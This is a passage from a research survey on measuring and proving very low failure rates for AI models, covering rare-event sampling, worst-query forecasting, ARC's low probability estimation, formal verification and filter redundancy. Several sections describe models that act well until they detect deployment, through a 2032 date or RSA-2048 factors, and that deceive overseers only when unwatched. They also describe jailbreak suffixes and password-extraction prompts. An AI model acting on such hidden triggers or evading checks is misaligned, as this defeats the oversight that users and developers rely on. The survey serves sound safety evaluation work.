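Two other methods avoid building an unsafe model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start thousands of outputs from the original model and pause them at regular intervals. They copy the partial outputs that seem to be heading towards a failure and drop some of the others. Each partial output carries a weight, and copies split the weight of the output they came from, so the final estimate is unbiased.

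They tried this on a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, and estimated how often one opening would lead to a toxic story. A direct count found 13 toxic stories in about a million, a rate of 1.24 in 100,000. With 14,336 samples per run, the best version of the new method averaged 1.25 in 100,000 over 40 runs, but the standard deviation between runs was larger than the rate itself, so any single run could be far off. The tests on larger models covered only rates from about 0.25% to 4%, which direct sampling can measure fairly easily.

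The method's main advantage appears when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story and reused their old samples. Two methods that depend on a proposal, including a version of the steering method, gave estimates about 60% too low because their proposals had concentrated on the original kind of failure. The new method's best estimates were within about 2% of the direct count.

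Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrow a technique that physicists use to study rare changes in molecules. They take a finished story, cut it at a random point and have the model rewrite the rest. They accept or reject the new version by a rule that favours extreme results. They repeat this many times with different strengths of bias, then combine the samples and correct for the bias.

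They looked for stories with an unusually high reading age, written by an even smaller model with 8 million parameters. With about 8 million completions, they estimated probability densities down to roughly 10^-10. For the probability the model assigned to its own text, the estimates went down to about 10^-14. Direct sampling of about 4 million stories could confirm only the estimates above roughly 10^-6. When they doubled the length of the simulations, some estimates in the far tail changed by about as much as their own value, so those are probably accurate only to an order of magnitude.

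This technique works best when the failure can be measured by a score that changes gradually, such as reading age, because the search can move towards the failure in small steps. Many harms give no such signal until they happen. Dorman and colleagues note that testers would need to invent a substitute score that changes more gradually for these harms.

### Forecasting the worst query

A developer also needs to know about prompts that nobody has tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries to try to predict how dangerous the worst of many thousands would be.

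The method starts with each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. It converts each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of queries expected to score at least that high. In a sample of 1,000 queries, that fraction is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and about 1 in 100 for the tenth highest. The method then fits a straight line through the ten points and extends it to smaller fractions.

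For example, suppose 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.06%, and 1 in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1.1%. The corresponding scores are about −2.0 and −1.5, so the score rises by 0.5 when the query is ten times rarer. Extending that trend gives a score of −1.0, or a probability of 6.6%, for 1 query in 10,000, and a score of −0.5, or 19%, for 1 in 100,000. A developer whose test queries each succeeded at most about 1% of the time should therefore expect a deployment with 100,000 queries to include one that succeeds about a fifth of the time.

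The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values approach one of three types of distribution as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assumed the Gumbel type.

The researchers tested the forecasts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the models' base versions, using up to 100,000 computer-generated queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. In most of these tests, they chose one specific harmful sentence as the unwanted behaviour because they could calculate its probability exactly, without sampling. They forecast how likely the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to produce the behaviour.

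The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method was more accurate in a smaller test of whether actual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku contained useful instructions, where the typical error was about a factor of 1.5.

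Schwarzer and Niekum found that the line fits well when the tail shrinks exponentially, but poorly for normal, lognormal and Pareto distributions or for any score with a fixed maximum. With a typical tail, the forecast tends to be too high, which is the safer error. But it can be far too low if the sample misses a rare group of dangerous inputs.

One experiment used a program that navigates grids, 0.15% of which are full of traps. A sample of 100 grids has an 86% chance of containing no such grid, while a deployment of 2,000 should contain about three. In an illustration with a language model guarding a password, the forecast for the worst prompt was a 35% chance of a leak, but the true figure was 93%. For several scores measured on real chatbot conversations, the shape of the tail varied widely from one score to another and with sample size.

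To address this, they train the model so that its tail is easier to forecast. Penalising forecast errors alone often made models predictable by making them fail more, so the training also blocks any change that would directly raise the risk on a prompt. It reduced the squared error of the worst-case forecast for a small Qwen model about 60-fold on passwords the model had not seen in training.

The highest probability of a leak also fell, by about 40 orders of magnitude. That is a factor of about 2^133, so tests of trained models can produce numbers of cryptographic size. The measured probability is that the model's next token is the password, on the worst prompt in a fixed collection. Testers can read this probability exactly, even when it is extremely small. But it doesn't account for an attacker who uses a prompt outside the collection or gets the model to reveal the password later in its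 answer.

### Where the checks stop

Confirming an estimated failure rate of 1 in 100,000 takes several hundred thousand direct samples. Direct sampling can't practically confirm an estimate of one in a trillion, which depends entirely on an assumption that researchers have tested only at much higher rates. Importance sampling assumes that the proposal covers every important kind of failure, while ALE and blended models assume that a line stays nearly straight.

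These assumptions become harder to defend as the estimate gets smaller. Suppose an extrapolation gives a failure rate of 10^-12, but the model also fails in an unrelated way with probability 10^-8. The true rate is then about 10^-8, and the samples used for the extrapolation may contain no sign of the unrelated failure. The chance that an assumption is false limits the cryptographer's failure probability in much the same way.

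Grading errors limit these estimates just as they limit direct counts. ALE's tests avoided most of this problem because a program could check whether the code was insecure. Angell and colleagues used a language model as the grader and acknowledged that such graders make mistakes.

None of these estimates covers an adaptive attacker, because they apply to a fixed prompt or a fixed source of prompts. Jones and colleagues say that their forecasts assume attackers who don't adapt. The 300-million-fold difference between two wordings of one question shows how much an attacker could gain by searching for a better wording, even if the search isn't especially clever.

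Extrapolation also requires test prompts that come close to triggering the failure. A model might deceive its overseers only when it sees convincing evidence that nobody is checking its work. If no test prompt contains such evidence, the elicitation probability may be practically zero on every one, and the highest scores won't help predict what the model does when the evidence appears. Steering the model might bring out the deception, but only if the testers have examples of similar behavior to steer towards.

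Most of the methods also require access to a model's weights or its full token probabilities, so outsiders can't use them on the leading commercial models. Apart from Jones and colleagues' work on Claude, nearly all the tests used small models. Developers of larger models could apply the methods themselves, but nobody has yet published a test on a current frontier model.

### The range in bits

The table shows roughly how far direct counts or exact calculations support each method.

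| Method | Model | Samples per estimate | Lowest rate checked | As a power of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling failure-prone maths problems | Three small models | Up to 1 million | 1.7 in 10,000 | 2^-12.5 |
| Importance sampling with steering | Five small open models | 500 to 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2^-13.3 |
| ALE | Qwen3 8B | 1,024 graded | A few in 100,000 | About 2^-15 |
| Weighted ensemble | Story model, 33 million parameters | 14,336 | 1.2 in 100,000 | 2^-16.3 |
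| Extreme-value forecast | Claude 3 and 3.5 | 100 to 1,000 queries | Worst of 90,000 queries | 2^-16.5 |
| Blending two models | Qwen3 4B | 10 to 100 per blend | 1 in 100,000 (ranking only) | 2^-16.6 |
| Repeated rewriting | Story model, 8 million parameters | About 8 million | About 1 in a million | About 2^-20 |

The rates differ in what they describe. For instance, the extreme-value forecast is about how rare a dangerous query is, while most of the others are about how often one prompt produces a failure.

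The larger efficiency gains over direct sampling, 10-fold to 156-fold, correspond to about 3 to 7 bits. Published estimates that have not been checked directly go as low as about 2^-38 for the probability of a harmful answer and 2^-47 for the density of an unusual story. Getting from 2^-20 to 2^-128 would take another 108 bits.

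## Can a failure probability be computed or proved from a model's weights?

Researchers have computed some failure probabilities, and proved others to be zero, for small networks and precisely stated properties. Nobody has yet computed or proved a low rate for the kinds of failure that people worry about in language models.

Cryptographers routinely compute failure probabilities, as the designers of ML-KEM did for its decapsulation failures. A trained neural network is also a fixed calculation, so its failure probability is a definite number once someone specifies the input distribution and a test for failure. An algorithm might be able to compute that number from the weights without observing a failure.

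### Low probability estimation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, calls this problem low probability estimation. It starts from a model M, a formally specified input distribution D, and a property C that equals 1 if an output is a failure and 0 otherwise. The task is to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 for an input x drawn from D, when that probability is too small to estimate by direct sampling.

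ARC is especially concerned about models that behave well only until they detect that training is over. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. An auditor could estimate the chance of a catastrophe over an input distribution broad enough to give every situation in real use a nonzero probability.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton tested four estimation methods on small transformers (the type of network behind language models) with one, two and four layers. They used eight input distributions, such as strings of random English words, and drew each token independently. The rare event was the model ranking a particular target token as the most likely to come next.

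For each distribution and model, they measured probabilities with 2^32 runs (about 4 billion) and picked 256 targets with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each method could use only 2^16 runs (about 65,000). Direct sampling would be unlikely to produce any of the rarer targets in so few runs.

Two of the methods use importance sampling on the inputs. One samples tokens more often if they tend to raise the target's score. The other changes the input one token at a time, using a search adapted from one used to find near-gibberish jailbreaks.

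The other two methods extrapolate from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Quadratic logit decomposition splits the final 512 activations for each input into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, treating the parts as independent. This turns 2^16 runs into 2^32 artificial ones, enough to detect an event with a probability of one in a billion. The simplest method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the best rival score, and estimates the probability from the curve's tail.

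Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. The bell curve was barely better than guessing the same probability for every target, which is roughly how well direct sampling would do.

Wu and Hilton still preferred to pursue methods based on activations, because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that produces a particular 256-bit hash, but anyone who recognises the function can treat its output as random and estimate the probability of that hash as 2^-256. Probabilities as small as those in cryptography can therefore be estimated in principle, though this estimate depends on the assumption that the hash behaves randomly.

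Their experiments differed greatly from real use. The inputs were random strings of independent tokens, which are unlike real prompts. The experiments looked at single output tokens, but a developer could block a single dangerous token with a filter, and most serious harms would involve long outputs or a series of actions.

### Scoring estimates near zero

It is hard to score such estimates fairly, because the true values span four orders of magnitude. For a true probability p and an estimate q, Wu and Hilton used the penalty

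p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The penalty is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of p to q. An estimate ten times too low has a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a penalty of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite penalty, and importance sampling gives zero whenever it finds no input that produces the target. To avoid infinite penalties, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula they had fitted to the true probabilities.

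In July, Parulekar and Liu (2026) pointed out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that an auditor would not have the true probabilities. They designed a penalty that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more it penalizes an underestimate than an overestimate.

They also added their own method, which starts with a set of activation patterns and discards those in which the target token ranks furthest behind the other tokens. It records the share that remain, replaces the discarded patterns with altered copies of the remaining ones, and repeats this with a stricter threshold until the target token ranks first. The estimate is the product of these shares. For example, if half the patterns remain in each of 30 rounds, the estimate is 2^-30, or about one in a billion.

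When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, this method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. That bias might be useful to someone auditing a model for catastrophic failures but unwelcome to someone who has to investigate every alarm.

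The new method has weaknesses too. It draws activations from a fitted distribution that may be wrong in the tail, and some of those activations may not correspond to any possible text. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds. Even the "true" probabilities are imprecise at the low end, because an event with a probability of 10^-9 should occur only about four times in 2^32 runs, which gives its measured rate a relative standard error of nearly 50%.

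### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to gain far more by using a model's structure. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a program that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. Suppose each condition holds for one input in a million, and the structure of the model and the input distribution implies that the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then (10^-6)^3, or 10^-18. Estimating this by direct sampling would take about 10^18 runs. A tester who knows the structure can estimate the probability of each condition separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results.

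With seven such conditions, the estimate would be 10^-42, well below 2^-128, and would take about 7 million runs.

But this estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. Suppose one input in a billion is of an unusual kind that meets all three. The true probability is then at least 10^-9, a billion times higher than the estimate, and 3 million runs have only a 0.3% chance of including such an input. Because the samples will probably not show the dependence, the tester has to find it from the model's structure.

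The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that knowing a network's structure is always enough to estimate its average output at least as well as sampling does. Under the conjecture, every type of network has an estimator that takes the weights, an explanation of their structure and an error tolerance ε. The explanation is at most about as long as the list of weights. The estimator takes at most about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and its squared error is, on average, at most ε² times the variance of the output. Averaging 1/ε² random samples would give the same accuracy in the same time.

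The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not defined formally. Roughly, it has to deduce the answer from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. Suppose the explanation suggests that a network's average output over all 2^n possible inputs is 0, but the output is 1 on each of 100 inputs checked. An estimator based on sampling would put the average at about 1, whereas a mechanistic one would put it at 100/2^n, because nothing in the network's structure implies the same result on any other input.

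An explanation could state the answer without justifying it, so ARC requires the estimator to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

In ARC's plan, an algorithm must be able to use the explanation, but people don't have to understand it. A second process would build the explanation during training, using about as much compute as the training itself. ARC considers doubling the compute well worth it to avoid a catastrophe. ARC also expects an estimator that can match sampling on every network to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have so much structure.

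### Wide random networks

In May 2026, ARC researchers proved that they could estimate the average output of one simple class of networks more efficiently than by sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The researchers set the weights at random, as developers do before training, and assumed normally distributed inputs.

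Their algorithm starts with cumulants, which are summary statistics of the input distribution, and calculates how each layer changes them, without running the network on any input. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. Each neuron in a wide random network adds up many nearly unrelated numbers, so its distribution is close to a bell curve and the algorithm needs only the first few orders. If it tracks cumulants up to order K in a network of width n, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K.

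For networks of a fixed depth, the best version of the method reaches an error of ε in time proportional to n/ε², while sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The theorem covers networks with polynomial activation functions, but the researchers ran their main experiments on networks with the more common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

With four hidden layers and a width of 256, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The reduction was about a thousandfold with two hidden layers, but with eight, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithm often took longer to run than sampling, because the Center had not seriously tried to optimise it for real hardware.

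The advantage was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a neuron's input would exceed a high threshold, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 sample runs. With that many runs, sampling is nearly useless for probabilities far below 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's relative error was under 30% for probabilities of about 2 in a million, roughly 100 times smaller than 1 in 5,695. It outperformed every alternative they tried down to probabilities of about 2 in 100 million, or 2^-26.

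The theorem doesn't extend to cryptographic probabilities. It requires the tolerance ε to be "noticeable", a cryptographic term meaning that ε stays above 1/n^k for some constant k. This excludes negligible tolerances by definition. Even without that requirement, guaranteeing an error of about 2^-128 would take on the order of 2^256 steps, which is prohibitive.

A more immediate problem is that the networks people use are trained. The algorithm tracks only the simplest departures from a bell curve, but training can make particular complicated ones important. ARC suspects that the algorithm could work on trained networks if it were given "advice" about which departures to track, updated at every training step, but ARC has not worked out how to produce this advice.

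The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest in 2026 to improve its algorithms for random networks. AIcrowd, its partner in the contest, describes methods for trained networks as "the ultimate goal, and remarkably hard". Even very small trained models can be challenging test cases. Those in ARC's *AlgZoo* have between 8 and 1,408 parameters.

### Doubts about ARC's programme

David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, doubts that the approach will ever be useful for real models. His *Low Probability Estimation* (2025) called Wu and Hilton's experiments a negative result for ARC, because the method inspired by ARC's ideas performed worse than importance sampling.

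Matolcsi gave an example of the kind of question a useful method would have to answer. If someone gives ChatGPT ten random words from a dictionary, how likely is it to write at least 100 words and finish with "I want to kill you"? A story could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that Matolcsi saw no way to estimate their total probability.

Some of the necessary information may not be in the weights. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind all at once. To know how often that happens, an auditor has to know how often people write prompts with all three qualities. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi made the related point that GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of American history and the training data, so an analysis of the network can only take the reason as given.

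A correct estimate could still mislead. In another example, which Matolcsi credits to ARC's founder Paul Christiano, a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. A random 1,024-bit number has about a 2^-1023 chance of being one of the two factors, so the estimated failure probability would be far below 2^-128 over any input distribution that an auditor could write down today. Once somebody factors the number, anyone could trigger the failure by entering the factors.

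According to Matolcsi, ARC accepts that this is a problem and expects to need more sophisticated methods to solve it. ARC usually answers the objection about missing information by saying that an estimate only has to reflect what the model "knows". If the weights encode a connection between two features of the input, the analysis should find it, and otherwise the auditor doesn't need to know about it. After a year at ARC, Matolcsi still found it unclear what "knows" means here.

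Experimental results have improved a little since then. Parulekar and Liu's results suggest that estimates based on activations can compete with importance sampling on the same small transformers, although their method also relies on sampling and is not mechanistic in ARC's sense. The result on wide networks is a clear success for a mechanistic method, but those networks were untrained. For language models, Matolcsi's objection still seems right.

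ARC's returning executive director thinks the programme will probably fall short of its most ambitious goals. *Returning to ARC* (2026) describes two bets. The first is that every surprising result of a computation has an explanation, which the director thinks is very likely true. The second is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, which the director thinks is less likely than not. The director gives the programme about a 10% chance of reaching those goals before AI makes the researchers' work obsolete, but still considers it worth pursuing because it could work even if the usual alignment methods fail.

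### Certificates from random noise

Even a good estimator doesn't guarantee that a particular estimate is close to the truth. Other researchers have looked for proofs. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter, 2019) studies a method that works for large image classifiers.

The method turns any classifier into a more stable one. To label an image, it makes many copies, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and chooses the label that the original classifier gives most often. A small change to the image barely shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote by much. If the winning label has a probability of at least p under the noise, and p is above one half, then the label stays the same for every image within a distance of

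R = σ × Φ^-1(p).

Here Φ^-1 is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the researchers estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of the input, with a confidence error of δ = 0.001. If every copy gets the same label, p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. The test can't certify a larger radius with that many copies, however stable the classifier is. Doubling the radius would take about 500 trillion copies. Reducing δ to 2^-128 with the same 100,000 copies would lower the maximum radius only to about 3.1σ.

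Like a cryptographer's bound, the certificate covers every attack within its limits, but those limits allow only small changes to the image. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values in an image, would shift each value by about a third of one brightness level on a scale of 0 to 255. An attacker who puts a sticker on the photographed object can easily exceed the limit.

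For language models, researchers first have to decide what counts as a small change to a text. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Aounon Kumar, Chirag Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) considers changes such as adding a gibberish ending of up to a certain length to a harmful request. Its method erases different parts of a prompt, runs a safety filter on each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. When an attacker has added such an ending, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the method catches at least as large a share of these attacks as the filter catches of plain harmful requests.

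This is a real guarantee, but testers still have to measure how often the filter catches plain requests, so all the limits of ordinary testing apply. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request.

### Exact verification

Some proofs need no sampling. ACAS Xu is a system that helps drones avoid collisions. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace its large table of instructions. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons. It takes five measurements, such as the distance to another aircraft, and chooses one of five instructions, such as "clear of conflict" or a strong right turn.

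In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues tried to prove ten properties of these networks. One was that a network never chooses "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed.

Each hidden neuron passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If a verifier knows which of the 300 neurons are passing their input on, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. There are 2^300 possible combinations, but Reluplex can rule out huge numbers of them at once and splits the problem into cases only when necessary. It proved some of the properties, found inputs that violated others, and ran out of time on a few. The researchers also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast for every network.

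When such a proof succeeds, the failure probability for that property is zero, even against an attacker who can choose any input in the stated range. However, the proof usually treats the network's arithmetic as exact, while computers round their results. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used this difference to construct inputs that changed a network's answer even though a verifier had certified that no such inputs existed.

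Verifiers now handle much larger networks. Many calculate upper and lower bounds for every neuron, one layer at a time, and split the problem into smaller cases if the final bounds are too loose to settle the question. α,β-CROWN, a verifier of this type, won an annual competition for neural network verifiers every year from 2021 to 2024. The 2022 benchmarks included VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

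For VGG16, though, the task was only to show that small changes to a particular image would not alter its label. The bounds tend to loosen with every layer and with larger ranges of inputs. Verifiers also need the property stated as a mathematical condition on the inputs and outputs, and nobody knows how to state "the model never helps anyone build a biological weapon" that way.

### Compact proofs of accuracy

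A proof about inputs close to one image gives little information about a model's failure rate over an input distribution. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tried to prove bounds on overall accuracy. They trained small one-layer transformers on tasks such as finding the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63.

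This task has about 17 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove a model's exact accuracy by trying them all. Each additional number in the input multiplies the work by 64, and trying every input would be infeasible for a language model. The researchers therefore looked for shorter proofs based on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's weights produce its behaviour. For example, if a model works by attending most to the largest number, they can check that step directly instead of trying every combination.

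"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" develops 102 proof strategies and tests them on models from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and a more accurate understanding led to tighter bounds on its performance.

The main obstacle was noise in the weights, the many small irregularities in a trained network that follow no apparent pattern. A proof has to allow for all of them pushing the output in the wrong direction at once, and these allowances add up until the bound is too weak to be useful.

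This is a large part of the case for ARC's approach. Its estimators treat such irregularities as unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise, which means they mostly cancel out in the estimate. This assumption is usually closer to the truth than the worst case, but the resulting estimate is not a guaranteed bound.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a more ambitious use of proofs. It requires a world model, which is a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable. A verifier must then produce a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

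The proof may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. It also doesn't have to cover a large neural network directly, because the network could propose a plan or a simpler control program for the verifier to check.

Critics think the world model and the specification are the weak points. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof establishes facts about a mathematical model, while the dangers are in the physical world, which is far too complicated to model in the necessary detail. For example, to prove that a DNA synthesis machine will never make anything dangerous, someone would first need a formal description of every sequence that could harm people, and making proofs easier to produce would not supply one.

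Supporters reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete. Engineers can make pessimistic assumptions about anything uncertain, and they can begin with limited settings that they already understand well. They add that any other argument that a system is safe also depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so people can challenge them.

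*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explores one way to handle the uncertainty. The system weights many hypotheses about how the world works by how well they fit the evidence. Before an action, it looks for a hypothesis that is still plausible and predicts a high probability of harm, and it can reject the action if that probability is too high. This gives some protection against trusting the wrong hypothesis, but the mathematical guarantee requires the true hypothesis to be among those considered.

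The reply is convincing for narrow systems such as ACAS Xu, where a few measurements describe the situation, but weaker for a general-purpose assistant. Cryptographers rely on only a few unproved assumptions, but a world model for a hospital or power grid might contain thousands. If it had 1,000 independent assumptions, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being seriously wrong, the chance that at least one was seriously wrong would be about 1%, even if the verifier had proved a failure probability of 2^-128.

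## Can a tiny failure probability be built from unreliable parts?

Computer scientists routinely combine steps that each fail up to a quarter of the time into procedures that fail with probability 2^-128. This works because the steps fail independently on every input. The safeguards around AI models tend to fail on the same inputs, so adding another usually makes failures only a few times rarer, and sometimes hardly reduces them.

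### Repeating a randomised test

The Miller–Rabin primality test is the standard example. To test an odd number n, a computer writes n − 1 as 2^e × d, where d is odd, and picks a random base a between 1 and n − 1. It calculates a^d modulo n, then squares the result up to e − 1 times, each time modulo n. If n is prime, either the first result is 1 or one of the results is n − 1. If neither happens, n is certainly composite (it has factors other than 1 and itself).

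A composite number can still pass by chance. For 91, which is 7 × 13, d is 45 and no squaring is necessary. Base 2 gives 57, which proves that 91 is composite, but base 10 gives 90, so 91 passes. It passes with 18 of the 90 possible bases, or one in five. No odd composite passes with more than a quarter of them, so the probability that one passes k rounds with independent random bases is at most 4^-k, or 2^-128 for 64 rounds.

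This limit holds even when an attacker chooses the number, provided the attacker can't predict the bases. In *Prime and Prejudice*, Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues (2018) constructed composites that four cryptographic libraries would always accept, however many rounds the libraries ran, because they picked their bases from a fixed list of primes. Another library started its random number generator from the same state every time, so a composite built for it was certain to pass 15 rounds.

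OpenSSL's primality test used random bases, and its documentation gave an error probability below 2^-80. But Albrecht and colleagues found composites that it accepted one time in 16, because it ran only two rounds on large numbers. Two rounds are enough for numbers that the software generates at random, since very few large composites pass with close to a quarter of the bases. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* specifies four rounds to reach 2^-128 when generating a 1,536-bit prime, while its formula for checking someone else's number gives 64 rounds.

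The error probability therefore rose from 2^-80 to 2^-4 when an attacker, rather than a random generator, chose the numbers. In *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing*, Massimo and Paterson (2020) designed a replacement test that errs with probability at most 2^-128 on any input, and OpenSSL's developers adopted it for version 3.0.

### Majority voting

One failed round proves that a number is composite, so Miller–Rabin doesn't need a vote. When a procedure can err in either direction, the usual remedy is to run it k times and take the majority answer. If each run errs independently with probability p, and p is below one half, the Chernoff bound says that the majority is wrong with probability at most

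(2 × √(p(1 − p)))^k.

For p = 10%, this is 0.6^k, which falls below 2^-128 at 174 runs. For p = 1/3 it takes 1,507 runs, and for p = 49% about 440,000.

Here p must be the error probability on the particular input, not an average over many inputs. Repeated runs of a language model usually involve fresh randomness, but some questions are much harder than others. Suppose a model answering yes-or-no questions errs 10% of the time on easy questions and 70% of the time on hard ones, which make up 5% of the total. Its average error rate is 13%. A majority vote over many runs removes nearly all the errors on easy questions but makes the model wrong almost every time on hard ones, so the error rate levels off at 5%.

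Some mathematical functions can be computed reliably with an unreliable program, using a method that Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld described in 1990. Suppose a program multiplies its input by a fixed number, modulo N, and is wrong on an unknown 10% of inputs. To find the answer for x, a user picks a random r, runs the program on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each of those inputs is uniformly random by itself, so the chance that either answer is wrong is at most 20%, whatever x is. Repeating this about 400 times with a new r each time and taking a majority vote brings the error below 2^-128. Nobody knows a comparable way to replace a request to a chatbot with random requests whose answers combine into the right one.

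### Twenty-three filters

Suppose a company checks incoming material with 23 filters, and an attack gets through only if every filter misses it. If each filter misses 2% of attacks and the misses are independent, the probability that an attack gets through is 0.02^23, or about 2^-130.

Now suppose that 1% of the attacks that each filter misses can defeat every filter. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several safeguards at once. These attacks make up 1% of 2%, or 2 × 10^-4, of all attacks, and adding more filters will not stop them.

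| Filters | Attacks missed if misses are independent | Attacks missed if 1% of misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.059% |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 0.0208% |
| 23 | about 2^-130 | 0.0200% |

The last 20 filters barely lower the failure probability. Halving the share of common failures would lower it far more, but to reach 2^-128 that share would have to be below about 1.5 × 10^-37, and no test could confirm a share that small. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* makes the same objection to backup software in aircraft. It argues that, at the reliability aviation requires, experiments can't justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

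Extra filters also block legitimate users. If each of the 23 wrongly flags an independent 1% of ordinary requests, together they reject 21%.

### Separately written programs

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer takes the majority output. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs.

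Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if their failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not at the limited precision the task required. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody, or that testing tends to catch one person's slips and miss the misconceptions that programmers share.

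Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had shown in 1985 why programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input x. Two such programs both fail on a random input with probability

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If programs failed independently, the probability that two fail together would equal the first term alone, which requires every input to be equally hard. Suppose that one input in 1,000 makes half of all programs fail, and that no program fails on any other input. Programs then fail 0.05% of the time on average, but two programs chosen at random fail together 1,000 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

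Advocates of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment forty years later with AI agents as the programmers. They used the original specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test.

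The table compares the two experiments. The voting figures for the students' programs and both predictions in the last row are estimates from the published counts.

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Same, if failures were independent | about 126 | about 115 |
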